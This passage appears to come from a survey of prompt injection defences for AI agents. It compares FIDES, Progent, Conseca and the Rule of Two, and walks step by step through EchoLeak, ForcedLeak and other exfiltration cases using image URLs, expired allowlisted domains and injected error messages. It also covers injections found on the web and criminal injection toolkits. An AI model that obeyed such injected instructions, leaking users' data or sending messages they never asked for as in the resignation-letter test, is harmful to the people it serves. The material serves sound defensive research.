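|---|---|---|---|---|
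| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% | 42.9% |

The averages, weighted by number of tasks, are about 81%, 45% and 62%. Hiding untrusted text therefore recovers nearly half the loss. Much of the remaining loss in banking is deliberate. Many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file removes the agent's permission to make payments.

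Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES. In practice, agents without labels often ask the user before any action with consequences, while these tests count a blocked call as a failure and never let the user approve it. They therefore counted how many approvals each design would need on AgentDojo. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. These are their results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

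| Agent | Approvals needed, all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can mark the email as trusted once instead of approving ten tool calls. This saves effort but makes a mistake more harmful, because an injection the user overlooks in that email gets the same trust as the ten jobs.

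These designs also depend on someone labelling the data correctly. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company can't know which fields unseen attacks will use. It could instead treat all outside data as untrusted, but then more tasks would need approval.

### Permissions for each task

Companies often control what software can do by giving it an account with certain rights. But an agent's account usually has to cover many tasks, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not establish which actions the agent is authorised to take. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent would get only the permissions it needs for the current task.

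*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies that principle to individual tool calls. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. If the user wants a summary sent to a manager, the policy might allow the assistant to read recent mail and to send email only to the manager's address. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error message, so the assistant can't forward the contracts to the stranger but can continue with the summary. Progent needs no labels, but it doesn't track what the assistant puts in a permitted email.

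Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request, so a language model writes it from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, these initial policies alone reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%.

Some tasks need more permissions later. If the user asks the assistant to carry out the jobs in Alice's email, the first policy may allow only a search for that email. Once the assistant has read it, the language model can propose a new policy, but an injection may influence the proposal. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can decide questions of logic exactly, to compare the new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

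A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that it allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of the proposed updates did.

In their main tests, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time on AgentDojo and 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB, down from 70.3% on ASB without the defence. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Three adaptive attacks, including an automated one, raised the AgentDojo rate only slightly. These are good results, but they exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different hotel.

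### When a language model writes the policy

The software enforces a policy exactly as written, including any mistakes in it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent policies by hand, and that a hostile tool result could lead the language model to loosen the rules during an update. The solver will detect that the rules have become looser, but it can't determine whether the user's task requires the change, because a legitimate request in Alice's email and an injected one can lead to the same new rule.

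Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, avoid such updates. In their system, Conseca, a language model writes one policy for each request. The model sees only the request and information the developer trusts, such as the user's name, known email addresses and the names of files. The model also gives a reason for each rule, which a person can check. In one example, the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy allows replies to work addresses if the subject line includes "urgent", and forbids deleting any mail.

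That policy still lets an injection send any document to any work address with an urgent subject line. Such rules are also easy to get wrong. For example, a rule that only checks that an address contains "@work.com" would also accept one ending in "@work.com.attacker.example". Outsiders can also sometimes choose information that the developer trusts, such as the name of an attachment the user saves. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that even an email address could contain malicious instructions.

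In a test on 20 office tasks, the agent completed an average of 14.0 with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca and none with a fixed policy that prevented all changes. Some tasks failed with Conseca because it blocked harmless steps that weren't strictly needed, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the simple agent then got stuck. The security test used a single email containing an instruction to forward messages about security problems to a colleague. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. One email isn't enough to establish a prevention rate, but the test shows that the same action can be an attack or a legitimate task depending on what the user asked for.

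A task may also be inappropriate for a particular agent even if its permissions allow it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare an agent's behaviour with a profile of its purpose, drawn from company policy and the agent's role and configuration. On more than 10,000 recorded AgentDojo runs, the detector ranked a bad run above a good one about 95% of the time, compared with 84% when it had no information about the agent's purpose. This helps find misuse that a permission system would miss, but unlike Progent's rules, it depends on a model's judgement.

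### Limiting the combination of powers

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) proposed a much simpler rule, which is to avoid any agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can steal data through an agent with this combination, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. The original email assistant has all three powers. Users can also create the combination by accident when they connect several tools that each seem safe.

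Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to attacks that change or damage something. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three powers: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing anything or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. For the email assistant, a developer could remove any one of them:

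| Power removed | What the assistant can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Read and answer mail from trusted senders | Help with mail from new customers or strangers |
| Private data | Run in a test environment | Help with the real inbox |
| Free communication | Read everything and write drafts | Automatic replies to people not on a trusted list |

Meta also applies the rule to a travel assistant, which would have to ask before each booking, and to a research agent, which would have to browse without the user's logged-in accounts. An agent that writes code on a company's internal systems could work without constant approval, but only if software filtered out material from untrusted authors. Meta admits that the rule works poorly for agents that run in the background, when nobody is available to approve their actions.

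Neither Willison nor Meta tested these rules on a benchmark. If a developer actually removes one of the powers, attacks that need it fail however capable the attacker is. But Willison's rule covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files, but can't communicate, satisfies it and could still do a lot of damage.

It is hard to remove a model's ability to send data out completely, because almost any web request can carry data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a web tool in Claude that could open only search results, addresses the user had typed, and links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode,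 released in June 2026 for users at higher risk, restricts ChatGPT's outgoing requests more strictly, but it doesn't prevent injections from affecting ChatGPT's answers.

### Coding agents and sandboxes

Coding agents are difficult to restrict because they need to run commands, install packages and read other people's code. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses those commands can reach. If the sandbox contains no passwords or private files, a successful injection has little to steal. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because every new capability needs its own configuration. Instead of using a sandbox, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could approve actions one by one or turn off the permission prompts.

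Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and made it the default on most plans in August 2026. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested it for Anthropic on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 72 scenarios would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of scenarios.

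Willison remains worried about instructions that look like normal development work, such as installing a package that turns out to be malicious. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested similar attacks. The attacker controls a service that the user's program depends on, such as a test server, and puts instructions in its error messages. A coding agent has to read those messages to fix the program. The attacks succeeded in 94.8% of 3,000 trials with a simple research agent, 61.3% with OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% with Claude Code.

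Attack success depended heavily on where the agent encountered the text. With GPT-5.4-mini, the same words succeeded 8.9% of the time in a file, 35.6% in a log and 93.3% in an error message caused by the agent's own action. Codex and Claude Code resisted many attacks that named a suspicious command, but some worked again when reworded as general advice about the error. This probably explains much of the difference from the Trajectory Labs result, though the two tests may also have used different settings.

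Adding a general warning to the agents' prompts hardly helped. Explicit bans on certain operations stopped many more attacks but also made the agents refuse a lot of legitimate work. Fu and colleagues have proposed, but not built, a defence that would limit each service's messages to matters the service has authority over. A test server could then report that a test had failed, but its report could not lead the agent to change permissions on the user's files.

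### Whether people catch attacks

Many of these designs ask the user when the rules can't settle a case. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user will then stop every malicious call. With Progent, the attack success rate on AgentDojo falls from 1.0% to zero only if the reviewer has strong security awareness.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this rate doesn't by itself mean that users are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier in auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

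Fatigue explains part of this. The blog Hyrax reports that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Asking less often, as FIDES and Progent do, should therefore help, but even testers who had seen few prompts missed most of the dangerous commands. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval requests should show where the data came from and whether it is trusted, which might help more than asking less often. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests they read a plan more carefully than a single command. However, they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to security.

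The testers were not protecting their own work, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that auto mode is better. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to make them look routine, which would make them harder for both people and the classifier to catch. Anthropic warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier can block harmless actions as well as miss risky ones, and still recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

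Human approval should therefore count as prevention only as far as tests show that people refuse harmful requests. At the rate in Anthropic's study, it would stop about one dangerous command in seven. If people and the classifier made independent mistakes, adding human review after auto mode would reduce the share of dangerous commands that get through from 11% to about 9.5%. Auto mode also asks the user for permission if the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier has blocked, so a persistent injection may eventually reach the user, who is less likely than the classifier to stop it.

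## Incidents and official assessments from systems in use

Security researchers have used prompt injection to extract data from several commercial assistants. In the best-documented cases, they reported the flaw to the vendor before anyone is known to have exploited it. The recorded attempts by scammers and one state-aligned group instead targeted software that screens advertisements or malware.

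### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using its user's email and the company files that the user is allowed to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from a stranger could make it leak this material. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out the attack step by step:

1. The email read like a business request to its human recipient, so Microsoft's injection classifier let it through.
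2. When the user later asked Copilot a question, the software retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the email's instruction to put the most sensitive details into a web address in its answer. A filter removed outside links in the usual format but missed a variant that gives the address on a separate line.
4. The address was for an image, so the user's program tried to load it immediately, without a click.
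5. A security policy allowed images only from approved domains. The attack therefore went through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetched the attacker's address and delivered the data.

Copilot had no tool for sending email, but displaying an image was enough for the attack to work. The malicious email also included an instruction not to cite it as a source. The victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

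Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June rating the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek. It had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on customers. The only known use was a demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first injection "weaponized" to steal data from a working product.

Copilot now reportedly strips the variant links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. The first change filters content and the second restricts what Copilot may read, but neither changes the model.

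### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Businesses use Salesforce's Agentforce to build agents for sales and customer service. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes how researchers at Noma Security attacked it through a web form feature that outsiders, such as conference visitors, use to enter their details. Noma had recently raised $100 million for a product that protects agents, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw.

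The researchers hid an instruction in a form entry. Agentforce carried it out along with the legitimate instruction (The Hacker News, 2025). It looked up sensitive sales leads in the customer database and sent them to an outside domain through an image. Salesforce restricted which domains images could come from, but Willison points out that its approved list still included a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered that domain, and the leads appeared in their server's logs.

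Salesforce took back the domain, corrected the list and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates these fixes to 8 September 2025, 17 days before public disclosure. It also passes on advice to check existing sales leads for unusual submissions, which is sensible because an earlier attack would have left its text in the database.

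The repairs to Copilot and Agentforce mostly closed the route through which data leaked. Ordinary code can block such a route regardless of the injected text, and a vendor can add that code quickly. But the models still read outsiders' text alongside private data, so an attacker who finds another way to extract data may be able to use a similar injection.

About a year after EchoLeak, the data security company Varonis demonstrated another serious flaw in Copilot. The company combined three bugs so that one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could expose emails, calendar entries and files, The Next Web reports. Microsoft classified the flaw as command injection and had fully mitigated it by the time it published its advisory.

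### A coding agent

The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a prompt injection flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The attacker puts instructions in a software project's contents. After a developer opens the project and sends the agent a message, the agent can leak sensitive data through a feature called Kiro Powers.

Opening a project and asking about it is the normal way to use a coding agent, and programmers routinely open projects that strangers wrote, so the developer isn't careless by the usual standards. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what the developer will ask, whereas not knowing the user's request makes an email assistant harder to attack.

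### Attempts by real adversaries

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained a hidden message to any AI system reviewing the advertisement, stating that a compliance team had already validated it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a message fooled an AI ad reviewer in actual use.

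The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the group had put a prompt injection in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. The injected text mentioned nuclear weapons, presumably to trigger a model's safety training so that the tool would refuse to examine the script.

Limiting an agent's tools gives little protection against either attack. The ad reviewer's job is to judge text that the attacker wrote, and the harm is a wrong verdict, which the reviewer has permission to give. Marking the text as untrusted doesn't help much either, because all of it is untrusted. The operator can still choose a safe default, such as having a malware scanner send every file that its model refuses to analyse to a person. The text about nuclear weapons then draws more attention to the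 script.

### How common injections are on the web

The most informative count comes from researchers who have no security product to sell. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches by hand, grouping near-identical ones. Fewer than half were real injections, and the false matches included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The real injections were on 9,676 pages, about eight per million.

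The measured rate is far below the 1,000 hostile pages per million in the earlier detector example. At that rate, the same detector would produce about 1,250 false alarms for each real one. An agent doesn't visit pages at random, so its ratio of false to real alarms could be better or worse.

Most of these injections were not attempts at theft. Khodayari and colleagues found a further 3,312 through two services that scan internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. A text could have more than one purpose:

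| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's output, for example by demanding random numbers | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain private data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 in the last row asked only for the system prompt. In the web archive, site operators wrote about 81% of the injections, often in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Many seem to be protests against companies that collect web pages for AI.

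The texts also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes clues that a passage was hidden. In six runs, the model identified the injection but still followed it. The injections that *BrowseSafe++* replayed unchanged succeeded at a similarly low rate.

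The count is a lower bound. The archive contains few pages that require a login, and it misses pages that show an injection only to AI visitors. The phrase search can also miss injections that use new wording or other languages. Skilled attackers have good reason to use all of these methods, so the count is probably least complete for the most dangerous attacks.

Google searched monthly versions of the same archive using known phrases, its Gemini model and human reviewers. It also found mostly pranks, advice for AI summaries, attempts to deter crawlers and search promotion, along with a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The number of cases in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals, so the increase could be a small number of pages.

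Unit 42's figures look more alarming, but they are shares of an unpublished total and cover only the pages that Palo Alto Networks observed in its own monitoring. Of the injections it found, 14.2% aimed to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation, while the largest group, 28.6%, only sought irrelevant output. Unit 42's article also advertises four Palo Alto Networks products.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both Google's findings and a report from the security vendor Forcepoint. Forcepoint's examples, listed in Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants*, include a page that told models to write a poem about corn instead of a summary. Hackread attributes this to hackers, but the site's owner seems more likely to have written it, since site operators write many injections themselves.

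### Email and logged prompts

There is much less evidence about email, where an injection can reach a particular person's private data. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that the company had not yet seen hidden injections used regularly or on a large scale. This is more credible because Proofpoint sells email security and would benefit from a larger threat. However, the report gives an impression rather than a count, and the company can't count injections its scanners miss.

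The prompts that assistants receive in use would be better evidence, because they include the retrieved emails and web pages. Providers log these prompts, but the logs contain private material that outsiders can't inspect. The *BrowseSafe++* collection came from real browsing, but its filters were too selective to show how often prompt injections occur.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found | Commercial interest |
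|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion archived web addresses | Injections on about 8 pages per million | None apparent |
| Google | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages | Malicious injections up 32%, no total | Develops Gemini |
| Unit 42 | Pages seen by its own monitoring | Shares by purpose, no total | Sells web and AI security |
| Proofpoint | Attacks and criminal forums it monitors | No regular or large-scale use yet | Sells email security |

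### Injection tools for sale

Proofpoint did find criminals advertising tools that write injections, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The story reached the trade press in August 2026, for example in Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. The tools produce four kinds of bait:

- Emails with white text on a white background, which the recipient can't see but an assistant can read.
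- PDF files with an instruction to send the user's spreadsheets to an outside address. The sample was an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and antivirus scanners found nothing wrong with it.
- Calendar invitations with the instruction disguised as an agenda. The user's calendar added the sample automatically, before the user had accepted it. The text asked the assistant to upload data and then delete the instruction.
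- Web advertisements with an instruction in the description of an image, which a browser doesn't normally display.

The advertisements are not evidence that the tools work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the text hidden in the PDF and calls the techniques experimental. Nothing in the samples suggests that the sellers adapted them to a particular model, and recent models resist most fixed attacks. The tools matter more because they make attempts cheap, so a criminal who sends an injection to a million addresses can profit even if very few succeed.

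Criminals can also buy AI tools for more conventional attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that with one such tool, APEX AI, a beginner can use a single prompt to carry out an attack that used to require expert knowledge. Proofpoint suspects that few criminals have moved to prompt injection so far because deceiving people still works well. If that is right, the small number of attacks reflects criminals' incentives more than the strength of the defences.

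### What developers and OWASP expect

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) concerns an agent that browses the web using its user's accounts. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also calls deterministic guarantees "challenging" and aims instead to find attacks before criminals do, train the model against them and make new ones harder to discover.

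In one test, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI used this attack to train a new version of the model. OpenAI still advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check its requests for confirmation and avoid broad instructions such as "take whatever action is needed". The company's position had changed little by 2026, when the GPT-Red paper described robustness as far from solved.

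Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google combines fixed rules, trained detectors, prompted models and further training of Gemini. The fixed rules cover web addresses, combinations of tools and user confirmation, and Gavish explains that engineers can change them faster than they can retrain a model. This is probably why Microsoft and Salesforce made their urgent repairs in the software around the model.

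Ariel Fogel contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, and also works for the security company Pillar Security. At a conference in June 2026, Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved problem of architecture, because nothing inside a model reliably enforces different levels of privilege (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Until that changes, Fogel wants companies to concentrate on containing hijacked agents through fast monitoring, automatic shutdown and short-lived credentials.

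Fogel is also cautious about some common containment measures. In some attacks, a list of approved commands made the attacker's work easier because it included every command the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox. Fogel considers Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two helpful for limiting damage, but cites attacks that work with only two of the three capabilities.

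Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the 2026 Copilot leak, but its statement covers only that flaw, not prompt injection in general. Anthropic advises isolating Claude Code even in auto mode, which implies that it expects some attacks to succeed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection.

Fogel's account leaves the most room for a solution, because an architectural fault could in principle be fixed by changing the architecture. OpenAI's comparison with scams suggests that no such fix exists. Each seems right about a different part of the problem. A fake invoice with the wrong account number is a scam whether a person or an assistant reads it, and no change to the transformer will make the number correct. But software can already guarantee that an email won't add a tool call to a fixed plan. OpenAI's pessimism therefore fits a general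 browser agent, which has to read a page before it can decide what to do next, much better than it fits an assistant with a narrow, predictable job.

### Why incidents don't give a prevention rate

To calculate a prevention rate, someone has to know how many attacks took place and how many succeeded. Published incidents reveal neither, because their number is a product of four quantities:

published incidents = attempts × success rate × share discovered × share published

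Suppose that five thefts from an email assistant become public in a year. Very different prevention rates could produce that number:

| Attempts | Prevention rate | Successful attacks | Discovered and published | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 500 | 1% | 5 |

The third assistant has the best defence and the most victims.

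The share of attacks discovered may be low because a good attack leaves little for the victim to notice. EchoLeak hid its source, and one of the tools for sale instructs the assistant to delete the evidence. A vendor can search its own logs, so Microsoft's lack of evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak is more informative than a lack of customer reports would be, although the vendor has to know what to search for.

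Disclosure is selective as well. Security companies publish the flaws they find partly to attract customers, while victims may prefer to say nothing. A provider can also fix its own servers without telling anyone. Microsoft's advisory on the 2026 Copilot leak states that users have nothing to install and that it was published for transparency. The public record contains many demonstrations by researchers and few thefts, which could mean either that thefts are rare or that they are not disclosed.

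Failed attempts are the hardest to count. When an assistant correctly ignores instructions injected into an email, the email looks like any other to the user, and a detector that could identify every failed injection could also have blocked the successful ones. Even a complete count would describe only the attackers active in the year it covered, and attackers' methods have mostly been crude.

Developers can avoid these problems by attacking their own products, because they then know how many attempts were made. Gavish describes how Google runs the same simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with a defence switched on and then off. Gavish reports that hardening Gemini reduced the success rate of attacks but doesn't give the rate.

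## What earlier defences against injection and memory attacks achieved

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that programmers have discussed since the late 1990s. In both, a program joins its own instructions to untrusted text and then fails to keep them apart. Buffer overflows, an even older problem, let an attacker's data take over a running program. Because SQL injection and buffer overflows have long histories, we can use them to check some common claims about prompt injection, such as that separating instructions from data would end it, or that several partial defences combine into a strong one.

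### Parameterised queries

Many websites keep their data in a database and request it in a language called SQL. A program that looks up a customer's balance can build its request in either of two ways:

```
"SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
"SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?"
```

The first line inserts whatever the visitor typed directly into the query. If a visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`, the quotation mark after "tom" ends the name and the rest adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's balance. The second line is a parameterised query, which the program sends with a question mark in place of the name, supplying the name separately. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that the database then looks for a customer whose name is the entire string. It presumably finds nobody.

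No input can change the structure of the second request, however many times an attacker tries. The guarantee doesn't cover the value itself. A visitor could enter another customer's name, and the database would return that customer's balance unless something else checked the visitor's identity. An attacker can use a fake invoice to exploit the same gap in an email assistant whose tool calls are fixed in advance.

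The question mark can stand only for a value. Table names, column names and the sort order are part of the request's structure, so for these OWASP advises programmers to convert the visitor's choice into one of a few options written in the code. Jacob and colleagues protect their agents in much the same way, by letting outside text reach the planner only as numbers and fixed choices.

Some services couldn't do even that. If a website let visitors write their own SQL, parameterised queries wouldn't help, and its owner would have to limit what the database account could do. An assistant whose user tells it to follow the instructions in a supplier's email is in the same position.

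### Why SQL injection persists

The MySQL database has offered this protection since 2004. Twenty years later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI were still asking software companies to use it. They made the request in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), after a series of attacks on a file-transfer product. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected by those attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

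SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, ranks each weakness by how many published flaws it causes and how severe they are. The 2025 ranking drew on 39,080 records, and the number attributed to SQL injection had risen by almost 1,000 in a year, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025).

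Yet the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says SQL injection is now rare in websites. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which uses test data on more than 2.8 million applications, rates it low in frequency and high in impact. These accounts can both be right because the number of published flaws grows with the amount of software and with how thoroughly people search it, so it can rise while the share of applications with the flaw falls.

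SQL injection fails where programmers use parameterised queries correctly. The remaining attacks succeed where programmers forgot to use them or couldn't. If a programmer forgets in one query out of 1,000, an application with 500 queries has a 39% chance of containing at least one vulnerable query, and an attacker needs only one. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists 28,615 records that cite SQL injection. One of them, published in February 2026, describes a flaw in the part of a query that sets the sort order, where a parameter can't replace a column name.

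Text can also pass safely through one query and cause harm in another. A program might store a visitor's name correctly, then paste it into a second query because it now seems to be the company's own data. Agents protected by CaMeL have failed in a similar way, when one agent's summary of untrusted text became another agent's trusted request.

Better tools seem to have helped more than repeated warnings. Many programmers now use an object-relational mapper, a library that writes the SQL for them. *Awareness for Web Security*, from heise online, credits these libraries with part of the decline in SQL injection, though they make it much harder but not impossible. CISA and the FBI want companies to provide libraries that are secure by default. Agent developers would need something similar, because a design like CaMeL protects only the tool calls that go through it.

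### What attackers exploit

MITRE also ranks weaknesses using only the flaws in CISA's public catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited. The ranks in this table come from the Top 25 and from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*. An out-of-bounds write puts data outside the memory reserved for it, and a use after free accesses memory that the program has already released.

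| Weakness | Rank among all published flaws | Rank among exploited flaws | Exploited flaws in the Top 25 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | Outside the top ten | 4 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Use after free | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 1 | 20 |

The results for SQL injection are fairly good, but the counts are small, and MITRE warns that some kinds of exploitation are harder to detect than others. The counts also measure how many flaws attackers used, not how many victims each flaw had.

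The last row suggests that separation does not always end a class of attack. In command injection, untrusted text becomes part of an operating system command. Programmers can usually prevent this by passing the text as a separate argument, much as they would with a database, but command injection still tops the list of exploited flaws.

### Layers of defence against memory corruption

A buffer overflow happens when a program copies input into memory without checking whether it fits in the space reserved for it. The extra bytes overwrite the memory that follows. On the stack, where a program keeps its working data, this can include the return address, which is where the processor continues when the current function ends. In the classic attack, the input contains machine code, and the overflow replaces the return address with the location of that code, so the processor runs it.

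Engineers had recognised the danger by the early 1970s. Pant and colleagues, who compare buffer overflows with prompt injection, estimate that it took about three decades to develop a mature set of defences. Attackers found a way around each of the main ones:

| Defence | How it works | How attackers get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary (1998) | The program puts a secret number in front of the return address and checks it before using the address | Read the number through another flaw, then write it back unchanged |
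| Non-executable memory (in AMD processors from 2003) | The processor refuses to run anything stored in areas marked as data | Reuse code that is already in the program |
| Address randomisation | The system loads code at unpredictable locations | Obtain one address through another flaw and calculate the rest |

Non-executable memory separates code from data in hardware, but attackers could get around it by reusing code already in memory. They replaced the return address with the location of an existing library function, or with a chain of addresses that ran short pieces of the program in a new order. The processor never ran the attacker's input as code, so the separation worked as designed, but the attacker still took control. Branch steering is a similar attack on agents that plan in advance, since it uses only actions already in the plan.

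A later defence, control-flow integrity, limits a program to the jumps its designers intended. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the same name for CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan.

The classifiers that scan prompts for attacks are a weaker defence than canaries and address randomisation, although Pant and colleagues treat them as counterparts. An attacker who can't read a canary with 56 random bits has to guess among about 72 million billion possible values, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program, which may alert the owner. A classifier has no comparable secret, so an attacker can just reword the text.

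### Memory-safe languages

All three defences in the table are meant to make an overflow harder to exploit. Languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent most overflows, by checking the program before it runs or by checking each memory access as the program runs. Google has moved much of its new Android code to Rust. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, and their number fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. The number is better evidence than the percentage, which would also fall if other kinds of flaw became more common.

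Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code.

The difference is too large to dismiss, even though one flaw is a very small sample and people have had much longer to search the older code. Finding one flaw is statistically consistent with an expected number of up to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still roughly 900 times lower than the historical figure. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of the language's checks.

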